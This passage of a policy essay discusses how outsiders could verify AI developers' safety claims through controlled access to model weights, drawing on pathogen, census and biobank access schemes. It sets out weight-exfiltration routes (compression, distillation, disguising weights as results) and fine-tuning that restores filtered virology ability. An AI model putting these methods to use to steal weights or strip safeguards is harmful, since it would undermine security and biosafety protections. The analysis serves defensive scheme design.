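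Several harms that scientists had predicted did not occur. After 2002, the field published more papers per year and attracted more new authors. Research did not become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions that controlled access for everyone else. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) adds that American scientists did not leave in large numbers and that the US Army became much more collaborative.

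*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) gives the study's cost figures, and the last column here is calculated from them by division.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered by the laws) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

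Papers on *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, became more expensive too, so the laws cannot account for the whole increase. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would have risen at the same rate as *Klebsiella* papers anyway, the extra increase was a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the laws. Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research people were doing. Experiments on animals in high-containment laboratories are expensive with or without a security rule, and after the anthrax letters the government wanted more of them. Universities were also asking researchers to pay more of their own salaries from grants. Morse worked at CDC and co-chaired the committee that drew up the framework for the first select-agent rules, so he has some stake in their reputation, but the objection is sound.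 The rapid rise in funding is another possible explanation, because a field that suddenly receives a lot of money has to spend part of it on buildings and training before any papers come out.

Interviews show more clearly how the rules themselves slowed people down. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, says that every scientist she spoke to complained about the paperwork, and that some thought their work took twice as long. Research money was spent on guards, walls and cameras. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an army laboratory, said that in 1998 she got into its highest-containment rooms after about a month. By 2010, a new colleague needed six to nine months of checks before even starting to train in a lower-level laboratory. Some of this delay came from the army's own rules, which went further than the law.

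Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had died of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever after serving in Afghanistan. Across the field, the effect on foreign collaboration was mixed. Dias and colleagues found that after 2002 Americans wrote more Ebola papers with foreign co-authors, but fewer on anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. The anthrax result is odd, since that work should have faced the lightest restrictions.

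None of this measures replication directly, but a higher cost per experiment probably hurts replication more than original work. Funders and journals reward a new finding about anthrax much more than a replication of an old one. A laboratory that can afford only a third as many experiments is likely to cut replications first.

Reproduction can also become impossible if the material disappears. Some microbiologists believe that laboratories destroyed many collections of pathogens to avoid registering them. If so, nobody can use those strains to check old results. Morse replies that the evidence is anecdotal, that the regulators worked hard to find new homes for unwanted collections, and that some collections might have closed for lack of money anyway.

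Scientists who work with select agents seem to accept the restrictions. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% thought the government should regulate these agents. This is useful evidence that people who know the dangers consider the rules worthwhile, but the survey left out anyone who had already given up the work.

### Economists who live near a data centre

Secure environments have a more encouraging record. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) studies the US Census Bureau's research data centres, where approved economists can analyse confidential records of people and companies. The Bureau and its partners opened 31 centres in stages between 1994 and 2019. The paper tracks empirical economists and compares those whose university gained a centre with similar economists whose university had none.

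A centre on campus increased use of the confidential data by 116% to 118% over the average. Economists at those universities also published around 18% more papers in top journals, and official policy documents cited their work more often. Some of the gains went to people who never used the centre. They had colleagues who did, or had read and cited research based on the data, and they started asking similar questions with similar methods.

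Universities that win a data centre might have been improving anyway, and Nagaraj and Tranchero tried to rule this out. They found no sign that the universities were already pulling ahead or hiring heavily before the centre opened, and geographic fairness seemed to play some part in the choice of location. They also compared empirical economists with theorists at the same universities, who had no use for the data. When they left out the host universities and looked only at their neighbours, the effect remained, though it weakened with distance. A causal reading is therefore reasonable, although this is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

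The study cannot show whether secure access works as well as publishing the data would, because it compares economists who had a secure centre nearby with economists who had to travel to one. Top journals also have limited space, so an extra paper by one economist may displace another's, and the gain for economics as a whole may be smaller than 18%. Publication counts also do not show whether anyone used the data to check a colleague's result.

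Distance was a serious barrier. Economists without a centre on campus could travel to another city or work with somebody who already had access, but few did. Nagaraj and Tranchero found that this penalised people at less prestigious or poorer institutions most. Established researchers at prestigious institutions still account for most of the use, according to a later chapter by Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*. Sarathy, who is studying how the centres make their decisions, calls the access process "unpredictable, bureaucratic, and inequitable".

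A secure environment for weights could avoid part of this problem by letting researchers log in from their own offices. If the weights were dangerous enough to require a guarded room, most of the checking would probably come from the universities closest to it.

### Certified reproduction

Some researchers will never get into a secure environment, and journal reviewers usually can't either. One remedy is for a trusted person to go in and repeat the analysis for everyone else. A French service called cascad does this. Christophe Hurlin and Christophe Pérignon, academics in economics and finance, set it up to certify that published results follow from their code and data.

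Suppose an economist has used confidential French tax records. She sends cascad her paper and code, with a description of the data and software she used. The records stay in CASD, the secure centre that holds them, and a cascad reviewer gets permission to work there. The reviewer runs the code on the same data and compares the results with the tables and figures in the paper. Cascad then issues a certificate that grades how closely they match, which the economist can send to a journal with her article.

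Rerunning a study's code on its original data often fails to reproduce the results. Pérignon and colleagues ran code from 168 teams of finance researchers on the raw data the teams had used, and got exactly the same answers only 52% of the time. The code may depend on a file the author forgot to include or on an older version of a program. Sometimes the author has corrected a number by hand and forgotten about it.

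A certificate confirms that this code, run on these data, produces these numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that the numbers mean what the author thinks. If she dropped everyone over 80 without a good reason, the reviewer's computer would drop them too, and the results would match. Errors in the original records would be reproduced in the same way. The reviewer also wouldn't see any analyses she tried and left out, which OpenSAFELY's public log would show.

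A certificate also doesn't let a sceptic run a different analysis. If another economist suspects that the result depends on one unusual region, the quickest check is to remove that region and rerun the code. For that she needs her own access, or a service that accepts requests from critics as well as authors.

An outside body could run the same kind of check on a model. It could run the developer's safety test on the weights inside the developer's secure system and confirm that the model refused, for example, 98% of harmful requests. It would have to allow for some variation, since models often give different answers to the same question. The check would catch careless or invented results, but it would not show whether the harmful requests were too easy to refuse.

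### Who decides, and who gets turned away

A sceptic's access depends on who reviews her application. In the cases so far, that has been a company, a committee or a government.

| Who decides | Example | What they consider | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Google DeepMind, for the weights of AlphaFold 3 | Anything it likes, within terms that it wrote | Commercial users, and anyone the company prefers to refuse |
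| A data access committee | NIH's committees for dbGaP | Whether the project fits what participants agreed to | People without a suitable post at an institution, and institutions in certain countries |
| A government | The select-agent rules | Criminal and immigration records, and the laboratory's safety and security | People in categories set by law, and laboratories that cannot afford to comply |

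A company can decide quickly and consider circumstances that no rule anticipated. It can also refuse a critic without explaining why. A government applying fixed rules has much less freedom to do that, and applicants can find out in advance whether they qualify. But fixed rules also exclude people who pose no danger.

The select-agent law shows how crude access rules can be. The full list of people it bars, which Morse reproduces, includes people convicted of serious crimes, anyone under indictment for one, anyone a court has ever committed to a mental institution, and anyone dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. A microbiologist whom a court committed to a psychiatric hospital 30 years ago could lose the right to check a colleague's work on anthrax.

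Few people fail the check, however, and many more scientists probably never apply because their university has no registered laboratory. Morse reports that more than 13,171 people had approval at the end of 2012, compared with 8,902 in 2024. Part of the drop may be because the government has taken some agents off the list. Even so, about a third fewer people can now lawfully repeat an experiment with the agents that remain.

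Committees tend to exclude people based on their employment. Because dbGaP accepts applications only from permanent senior staff, a retired professor or a journalist with a statistics degree cannot apply. A student needs a professor who supports the project, which is a problem if the student thinks the professor's result is wrong.

Since April 2025, NIH has also barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from using its controlled-access data. The American government worries that hostile states could collect genetic and health information about its citizens. The ban covers everyone at those institutions, including Americans, but a Chinese citizen at an American university can still apply.

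Researchers in China had used some of these databases for years, and many of them lost the ability to rerun their own published analyses. A reader in Boston who doubts one of those papers can still apply for the data, but its authors can no longer use the data to answer her. Chinese law also restricts the export of genetic data on Chinese people, so a scientist in Boston may have similar trouble checking a result from Shanghai. Researchers in either country can still attempt a replication with their own patients, but if the results disagree, they cannot easily tell whether the populations really differ or someone's analysis is wrong.

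American developers may well face pressure to apply the same list to model weights. China has some of the strongest AI researchers outside the United States. Excluding them would reduce the risk of theft by a hostile state, but claims about the safety of American models, which other countries are supposed to rely on, would then come only from Americans and their allies.

### When the custodian made the claim

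NIH usually has little to lose if somebody overturns a finding from dbGaP, because other people collected most of the data and wrote most of the papers. An AI developer has more to lose because it published the claim that outsiders want to check, and it also holds the weights and decides who may study them.

Sometimes an author in this position helps a critic anyway. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student in Massachusetts, could not reproduce an influential finding by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that growth falls sharply in countries with very high public debt. They sent him their spreadsheet when he asked, and he found that a formula had left five countries out of an average. He and two professors published the correction, along with wider objections to the method. Herndon had no special credentials, and the correction depended on Reinhart and Rogoff's willingness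 to share a file that later embarrassed them.

The 2004 survey of biomedical researchers suggests that people should not count on this. Of the materials it covered, drugs are the closest to commercial AI models, because the company that supplies a drug often has a financial interest in the test results. Researchers were less likely to get drugs than any other kind of material they wanted. When companies did agree to supply a drug, 70% of the contracts restricted publication of the results in some way, compared with 26% of material transfer agreements overall. Many suppliers evidently did not use the standard 1995 terms, which protect the recipient's right to publish.

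Custodians can also end up as co-authors. Dorantes Gilardi et al. (2025), in *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies*, found that, on average, 59.6% of the articles based on a biobank's material had a member of that biobank as an author. This may be healthy, since the people who collected the samples know their faults best, but it means that many of these papers are not independent checks on the biobank's own work. Dorantes Gilardi et al. also found that biobanks more open to outsiders had more scientific impact, but this is a correlation, and good biobanks may simply attract more outsiders and more citations.

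A developer can influence a critic in subtler ways than refusing her access, even without acting in bad faith. If she works on its machines, it can prepare a response to her tests or fix the model before she publishes. It can end her access for breaking a rule, as UK Biobank did with institutions after the sale listings, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the rule was the real reason. She may also soften her conclusions because she wants access to the next model.

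Handing the material to a third party removes much of the conflict of interest. The repository that Furman and Stern studied had no stake in whether a deposited cell line confirmed the original paper. Horvitz's team gave its restricted data on DNA screening to IBBIS, so the team does not decide which of its critics may see the data. Few AI developers are likely to hand over their most valuable weights, but a developer could keep them and let an independent committee decide who uses them.

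The committee would still have to trust the developer about which model it was providing. When cascad certifies a paper based on French tax records, the author wrote the code but the state supplied the data, so she could not have altered the records to suit her result. A developer, by contrast, supplies both the model and the test. A certifier would have to establish that the weights in the secure system were the ones the developer used for its published claim and uses in its public service. A cryptographic fingerprint of the file would show whether anyone later swapped it, but the certifier would need access to the live service to confirm that the public was getting the same model.

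## What a controlled-access scheme for weights would need

A custodian of weights would have to prove that they are offering the right material, which custodians of viruses and patient records seldom have to do. The custodian would also face several other problems that the older schemes never had to solve. People who favour contracts, licences or secure environments each think that developers and governments can adapt most of their preferred tool to weights, but people who regard weights as information think that the features that made these tools work will be lost.

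| | What carries over | What fails | What somebody must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Standard terms that an institution signs once; a ban on passing on copies; a protected right to publish | The duty to return or destroy the material, because nobody can check it | Terms that cover fine-tuned models, adapters and, for dangerous models, distillation; a security standard with inspections; a penalty that several developers apply together |
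| Licence | Checks on people; a register of holders; surprise inspections; prosecution | Inventories of copies; a list of named items, which is out of date within months | A test based on what a model can do; an end date that depends on what open-weight models can do; licences for every site that holds the weights |
| Secure environment | Remote work; logs; an airlock; project approval | Output checks designed to protect patients; ordinary computers without AI chips | A limit on how much data leaves; experts who can recognise a dangerous result; proof of which model is running; an independent body that decides who gets in |

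A lawyer could draft the additions to a contract in a few weeks, whereas a licence would need a new law, and a secure environment would need chips, engineers and a budget. But the contract additions are the hardest to enforce, because most of them depend on the recipients' honesty once they have the weights.

### The five safes, applied to weights

The secure environment needs the most change to work for model weights. Its custodian could still ask the questions in the Five Safes framework, but most of the answers would be different.

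A health custodian judges a project partly by whether it will benefit the public. An AI developer using this test could reject an embarrassing study by calling its benefit too small. It would be better to ask whether the work needs the weights, and whether it could produce something dangerous even if everybody behaved well. Testing whether fine-tuning can undo a chatbot's safety training requires the weights, for example, while counting its factual mistakes does not. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules, a neutral body to apply them, a guaranteed deadline and a right of appeal. They point out that NIH's data access committees can take months and that researchers have complained of arbitrary decisions. A deadline matters even more for weights because they become outdated quickly.

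*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) puts the one-time cost of an online identity check below $2 per user. It proposes that chat services sort sensitive answers into categories and release each answer only to users with suitable credentials, such as a biosafety certificate for detailed questions about viruses. A secure environment could do something similar, since a team studying a model's mathematical ability has no reason to see its answers about virology.

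Neither an identity check nor a certificate shows what somebody intends. Designers of an environment for dangerous weights should assume that an approved user may try to steal them, and should require a second person to agree to every export. They should also tie each login to a physical key, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for the more sensitive pathogen data. If UK Biobank had required such keys, the people who got into its data through registered users' accounts would have needed one as well. A researcher can still lend a key to a colleague, but only one of them can use it at a time.

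The main decision about the setting is how directly a researcher can access the weights. If she controls the machine that runs the model, she can try any experiment, but she can also copy part of the weights into a file disguised as a table of results. Alternatively, she could send instructions to a separate system that holds the weights and returns only what she asked for, such as the model's internal states for one sentence. The National Deep Inference Fabric works roughly this way for public models. A separate system makes theft much harder, but its designers have to decide in advance which operations to allow, so an unusual experiment may be impossible.

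A controlled-access scheme would need to guard against some of the host's own staff. Confidential computing uses special hardware to hide a program's data even from the people who run the machine. In principle, it could stop the host's staff from copying the weights and the developer from watching the researcher's tests. Bloomfield and colleagues caution that few academics have access to this hardware, and that hiding data throughout a research project may be very difficult or impossible.

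Under safe data, a health custodian removes details a project does not need. A developer could similarly offer the least capable model that will answer the research question, perhaps a smaller one from the same family. That could be enough for studying how language models store facts about geography, but checking a claim about the full model requires the full model.

The custodian also has to review the data that researchers bring in, because training on it could make the model more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the case of Evo 2, a genetic model whose developers had deliberately left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Further training made the model better at spotting Covid-19 variants, and data on 110 such viruses were enough to get around part of that precaution.

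The meaning of safe outputs changes most. In the example of Huntington's disease in Scotland, the checker rejected a table because one cell described a single patient. In a study of a model, a cell might show that one attempt in 500 got past the safeguards, which identifies nobody and may be the most important result in the paper. The checker of such a study has to look for copies of the model and for results that would help somebody do harm, rather than for patients.

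A copy could be the original weights, a fine-tuned version, or a smaller model trained inside the environment. It could also be a huge collection of the model's answers, which somebody could use to train another model elsewhere. The larger copies can be detected by their file size.

Dangerous results are usually short, so a person has to read outputs before they are released. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that output checkers could block dangerous genetic sequences, usable protocols and advice on improving them, and release overall measurements or vetted summaries instead. This work requires a biologist more than a statistician. Reviewers could also use this power to suppress embarrassing findings, so the rules should let them remove a dangerous method from a paper but not the score that the method achieved.

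### What a limit of 100 MB a day would protect

The simplest way to keep copies of the weights from leaving is to limit how much data each project can take out. If the limit is 100 megabytes a day, the days a thief would need to steal a full copy equal the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, divided by 100 million.

| Model | Bytes per parameter | Size of file | Days to remove it |
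|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 2 | 140 GB | 1,400 |
| 70 billion parameters, compressed | 0.5 | 35 GB | 350 |
| 7 billion parameters | 2 | 14 GB | 140 |
| 7 billion parameters, compressed | 0.5 | 3.5 GB | 35 |

A thief would first compress the large model by storing each parameter less precisely. A model stored at half a byte per parameter often works almost as well as the original, so 350 days of protection is more realistic than nearly four years. Protection for that long would be excellent, since anyone will probably be able to download something better well before then. For the small model, 35 days is not much protection.

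Ten accomplices with separate projects could remove the compressed large model in 35 days. The custodian should therefore apply one combined limit to all the projects that use the same model. It could set this limit based on how long it wants the weights to stay secret. At 10 MB a day, the small compressed model would take 350 days to remove, and researchers could still take out most tables, graphs and code.

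A tight limit hampers some honest work. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 80 layers, each of which represents every word or part of a word as 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, a complete record of the model's internal states takes about 1.3 MB for each word or part of a word. A researcher could take out the record for only about 76 words or parts of words a day, fewer than this paragraph contains. She would have to do nearly all her analysis inside the environment and take out only the conclusions, so the environment needs good analysis software.

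The limit works much less well against distillation. A day's allowance of 100 MB holds roughly 25 million words and parts of words. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written with one of OpenAI's models. Those examples would have fit within one day's allowance. In the researchers' preliminary comparison, people rated Alpaca's answers about as good as those of OpenAI's model, although later work suggested that such imitations copy a larger model's style better than its knowledge.

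A thief could also distill the large model inside the environment, by training a model with 7 billion parameters on its answers, and then remove the small model in 35 days. The small model would lack most of the original's abilities, but a thief who wanted help with one kind of attack might need only one of them. Staff could make this harder by keeping transcripts inside, limiting the number of answers a project can generate and refusing to export any trained model.

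File size will probably also offer less protection over time. Developers keep finding ways to fit abilities that once needed large models into smaller ones, and many small models can run on an ordinary laptop. If a small model were dangerous, the custodian would have to rely on keeping its users away from the file, because the daily limit would delay a full copy by only a few weeks.

### Checking a developer's claim from the inside

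Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters. It has filtered dangerous virology out of the training data, and it claims that nobody can restore that knowledge by fine-tuning. Its evidence is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving laboratory problems. Chan and colleagues report that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and that the best model scored 43.8%. Suppose the developer's model scores 10%, and the developer's attempts at fine-tuning never raised it above 15%.

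An outside team suspects that the developer did not try very hard. Before starting, the team files a plan with the environment's operator, listing the training it will try and the score that would refute the claim. The operator records a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights.

The team first reruns the developer's test and gets a score of about 10%, so both sides are measuring the same thing. It then fine-tunes the model on textbooks and published papers, which staff check before they are brought in. It gives the same training to an open-weight model with a similarly low score. If neither model improves, the team's training was probably too weak to show whether the filtering works. If only the open-weight model improves, the filtering probably works.

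Both improve, and the developer's model reaches 31%, well above the virologists. The team takes out the scores, its code and the settings for each run, a few megabytes in total. The fine-tuned weights and the model's answers stay inside, where a second team can examine them. The developer has 30 days to comment on the draft and ask the operator to remove dangerous details, but it can't block the result.

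For this to work, the team needs several things that a health-data environment may not provide:

- Computing power. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so this model needs about 1.1 terabytes, or at least 14 chips with 80 GB each. If each run takes a day on 16 chips, ten runs take 3,840 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is about $11,500.
- Tools. The team needs standard training software, a way to add packages without waiting weeks, and permission to change the training method. If it can use only the developer's fine-tuning recipe, it can't find out whether a better one would succeed.
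- Logs. The operator should keep a complete record of every run, closed to the developer until the team has published.
- Storage. The original weights and the fine-tuned versions need to stay available for several years, even if the developer withdraws the model from sale.
- The right to publish. The team should have this in writing before it starts.

The chips may account for less than half of the cost. The operator also needs security staff, engineers to help with failed runs and experts to check outputs, and must pay them even when no project is running. Costs would be much higher for a frontier model, which may be many times larger than this one.

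Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress should pay to build a secure platform for pathogen data, and that user fees could help to run it. But fees would put off newcomers, as the licences for engineered mice probably did. NTI wants research funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers of biological tools who control access properly. Its interviewees warned that a platform would be expensive to maintain as well as to build.

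Developers could pay, since they earn money from the models and benefit when people trust their claims. But a developer that paid for each study separately would have some influence over which studies happened. It might be better for several developers to pay a fixed annual sum to an independent operator, which would divide the computing time among applicants.

Governments already supply some computing of this kind. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) describes a service at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, that runs open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI for researchers. Users at other national laboratories log in with accounts from their own institutions. The service is a useful example of how to share the cost of chips, though Argonne does not have to guard the models' weights, since anyone can download them.

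### Tiers for tools and tiers for data

A custodian would not want to apply all these controls to every model. NTI's January 2026 framework sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk. At each level, it sets one condition for people who receive the full model and another for people who use it through a hosted interface.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the hosted version |
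|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or DNA that nobody has tested in a laboratory | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that escape immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

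Hosting a tool lowers the requirements by one level. NTI reasons that a host can watch for unusual patterns of use and keep the tool's safeguards switched on. Hosting can also widen access, because users do not need their own chips or much technical skill.

The checks resemble those DNA-synthesis companies make on their customers. At level 2, the custodian confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation. At level 3, it checks a government identity document or speaks to the applicant by phone or video, and looks for evidence that she works in science. At level 4, it also reviews her project plans and may contact somebody else at her institution. NTI acknowledges that companies selling the most sensitive DNA sequences often go further, for example by asking for a biosafety officer's signature.

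NTI doesn't rule out giving approved researchers a copy of even the riskiest tools. The licence would forbid sharing it, and NTI suggests asking for a real signature instead of a click. NTI treats keeping the weights on protected machines that prevent downloading as optional. This seems too lenient at level 4, because NTI itself says that a user with the full model can remove its safeguards and share it without oversight. A single level-4 user who broke the licence would undo all the other checks.

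The framework deals more carefully with who might be left out. Common signs of legitimacy, such as affiliation with a well-known university, favour rich institutions, so NTI's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not an automated system, to make the decisions. Another said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that officials will cut their funding over the subject they study. An independent operator could reduce that fear by keeping applicants' names from the government, which a licensing scheme could not do.

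Bloomfield and colleagues put the control at an earlier stage, on the data that give a biological model its dangerous abilities. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels run from 0 to 4:

- Level 0 covers nearly all biological data, and anyone may use them.
- Level 1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants or people. Custodians would control access, log it and limit the speed of downloads.
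- Level 2 includes data on which species a virus can infect, for families of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals. Users would have to prove their identity.
- Level 3 includes data on what makes viruses spread among people or resist treatment. Custodians would approve each use, and researchers would work inside a trusted research environment.
- Level 4 includes data on variants that are more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than natural strains, from families of viruses with pandemic potential. Custodians would screen users in advance and add further technical controls.

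Researchers who trained a model on high-hazard data inside the environment could not take the raw weights out. UK LLC has the same rule for models trained on volunteers' records, but its purpose is to protect privacy. Keeping the data and the model in the environment would also give other teams a fair chance to check the work. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply their rules to companies as well as to researchers with government grants, but only to newly created data. They would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

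The scheme proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues assumes that a model needs special data to learn a dangerous ability. They admit that this is partly untested, and that some models predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If larger models can work out the rest from public sequences, controls on laboratory data will achieve much less than hoped.

Both schemes also come too late for tools that are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were already fully open, and it found no correlation between how dangerous a tool was and how easy it was to get. A new scheme could cover only tools that developers have not yet released, which would leave a gap unless the older ones soon become obsolete.

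### Security levels, guarded rooms and Los Alamos

The site that holds the weights also needs protection against thieves from outside. A 2024 study by RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal gangs and insiders.
4. The routine operations of the most capable hacking organisations, which mostly work for governments.
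5. The operations to which those organisations give top priority.

The 262 controls mentioned earlier are RAND's later proposal for reaching level 3. A scheme for sharing weights could require every host to reach the developer's security level, much as the select-agent rules require the sender and recipient of a shipment to meet the same standard. But the levels measure only protection against theft, so a site at level 5 could still turn away critics.

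The most cautious arrangement is a secure room in a guarded building, where researchers would leave their phones outside and use machines with no internet connection. They could not share a login with someone abroad, and staff could inspect whatever they carried out. But researchers who live far away would rarely come, as the Census Bureau found with its data centres. Secure rooms are therefore best kept for models whose theft could be catastrophic, with remote access for the rest.

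Weights have already gone into a building of this kind at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In January, OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement to run one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there. Scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. OpenAI promised to selectively review how the laboratories used the model in nuclear-security work, with advice from its researchers who had security clearances. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network.

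Neither statement mentions weights, but a computer can't run a model on its own chips without them. The journalist Joshua Keating reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and the weights in locked metal briefcases. He adds that the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet.

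This is good evidence that a developer will hand over the weights of a leading model if the host is secure enough. It also shows that the two sides can agree on who reviews uses of the model, and that scientists from several institutions can share one copy. Keating says demand was immediately overwhelming.

Sharing o3's weights with nuclear laboratories is weak evidence that outsiders could check a developer's claims under a similar arrangement. The laboratories wanted o3 for their own research, and Keating describes scientists typing questions to it from their desks, much as the public does. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said whether anyone there may fine-tune the model, read its internal states or publish what they find, and they have not published the terms for deleting the weights. Results from a classified network are also hard to publish, so a nuclear laboratory would be poorly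 suited to a study that depends on open criticism.

The move to the classified network also cut off some scientific projects that were using Venado, according to Vox. Outside users can lose access to a shared machine when the host's priorities change, so researchers would need guaranteed access for the length of their project.

The same three laboratories also send weights to each other. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype they trained together. Each laboratory trains the model on its own sensitive data and sends out only the updated weights, which software averages before the next round. One memorandum of understanding sets the rules for transferring the weights and managing the data.

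That is a contract for sharing copies, and it is easier to trust than most because all the recipients are secure sites under the same government agency. A developer could sign a similar agreement with two or three public computing centres. The centres would have to meet the developer's security level while admitting academics without security clearance, a combination weapons laboratories have little experience with.
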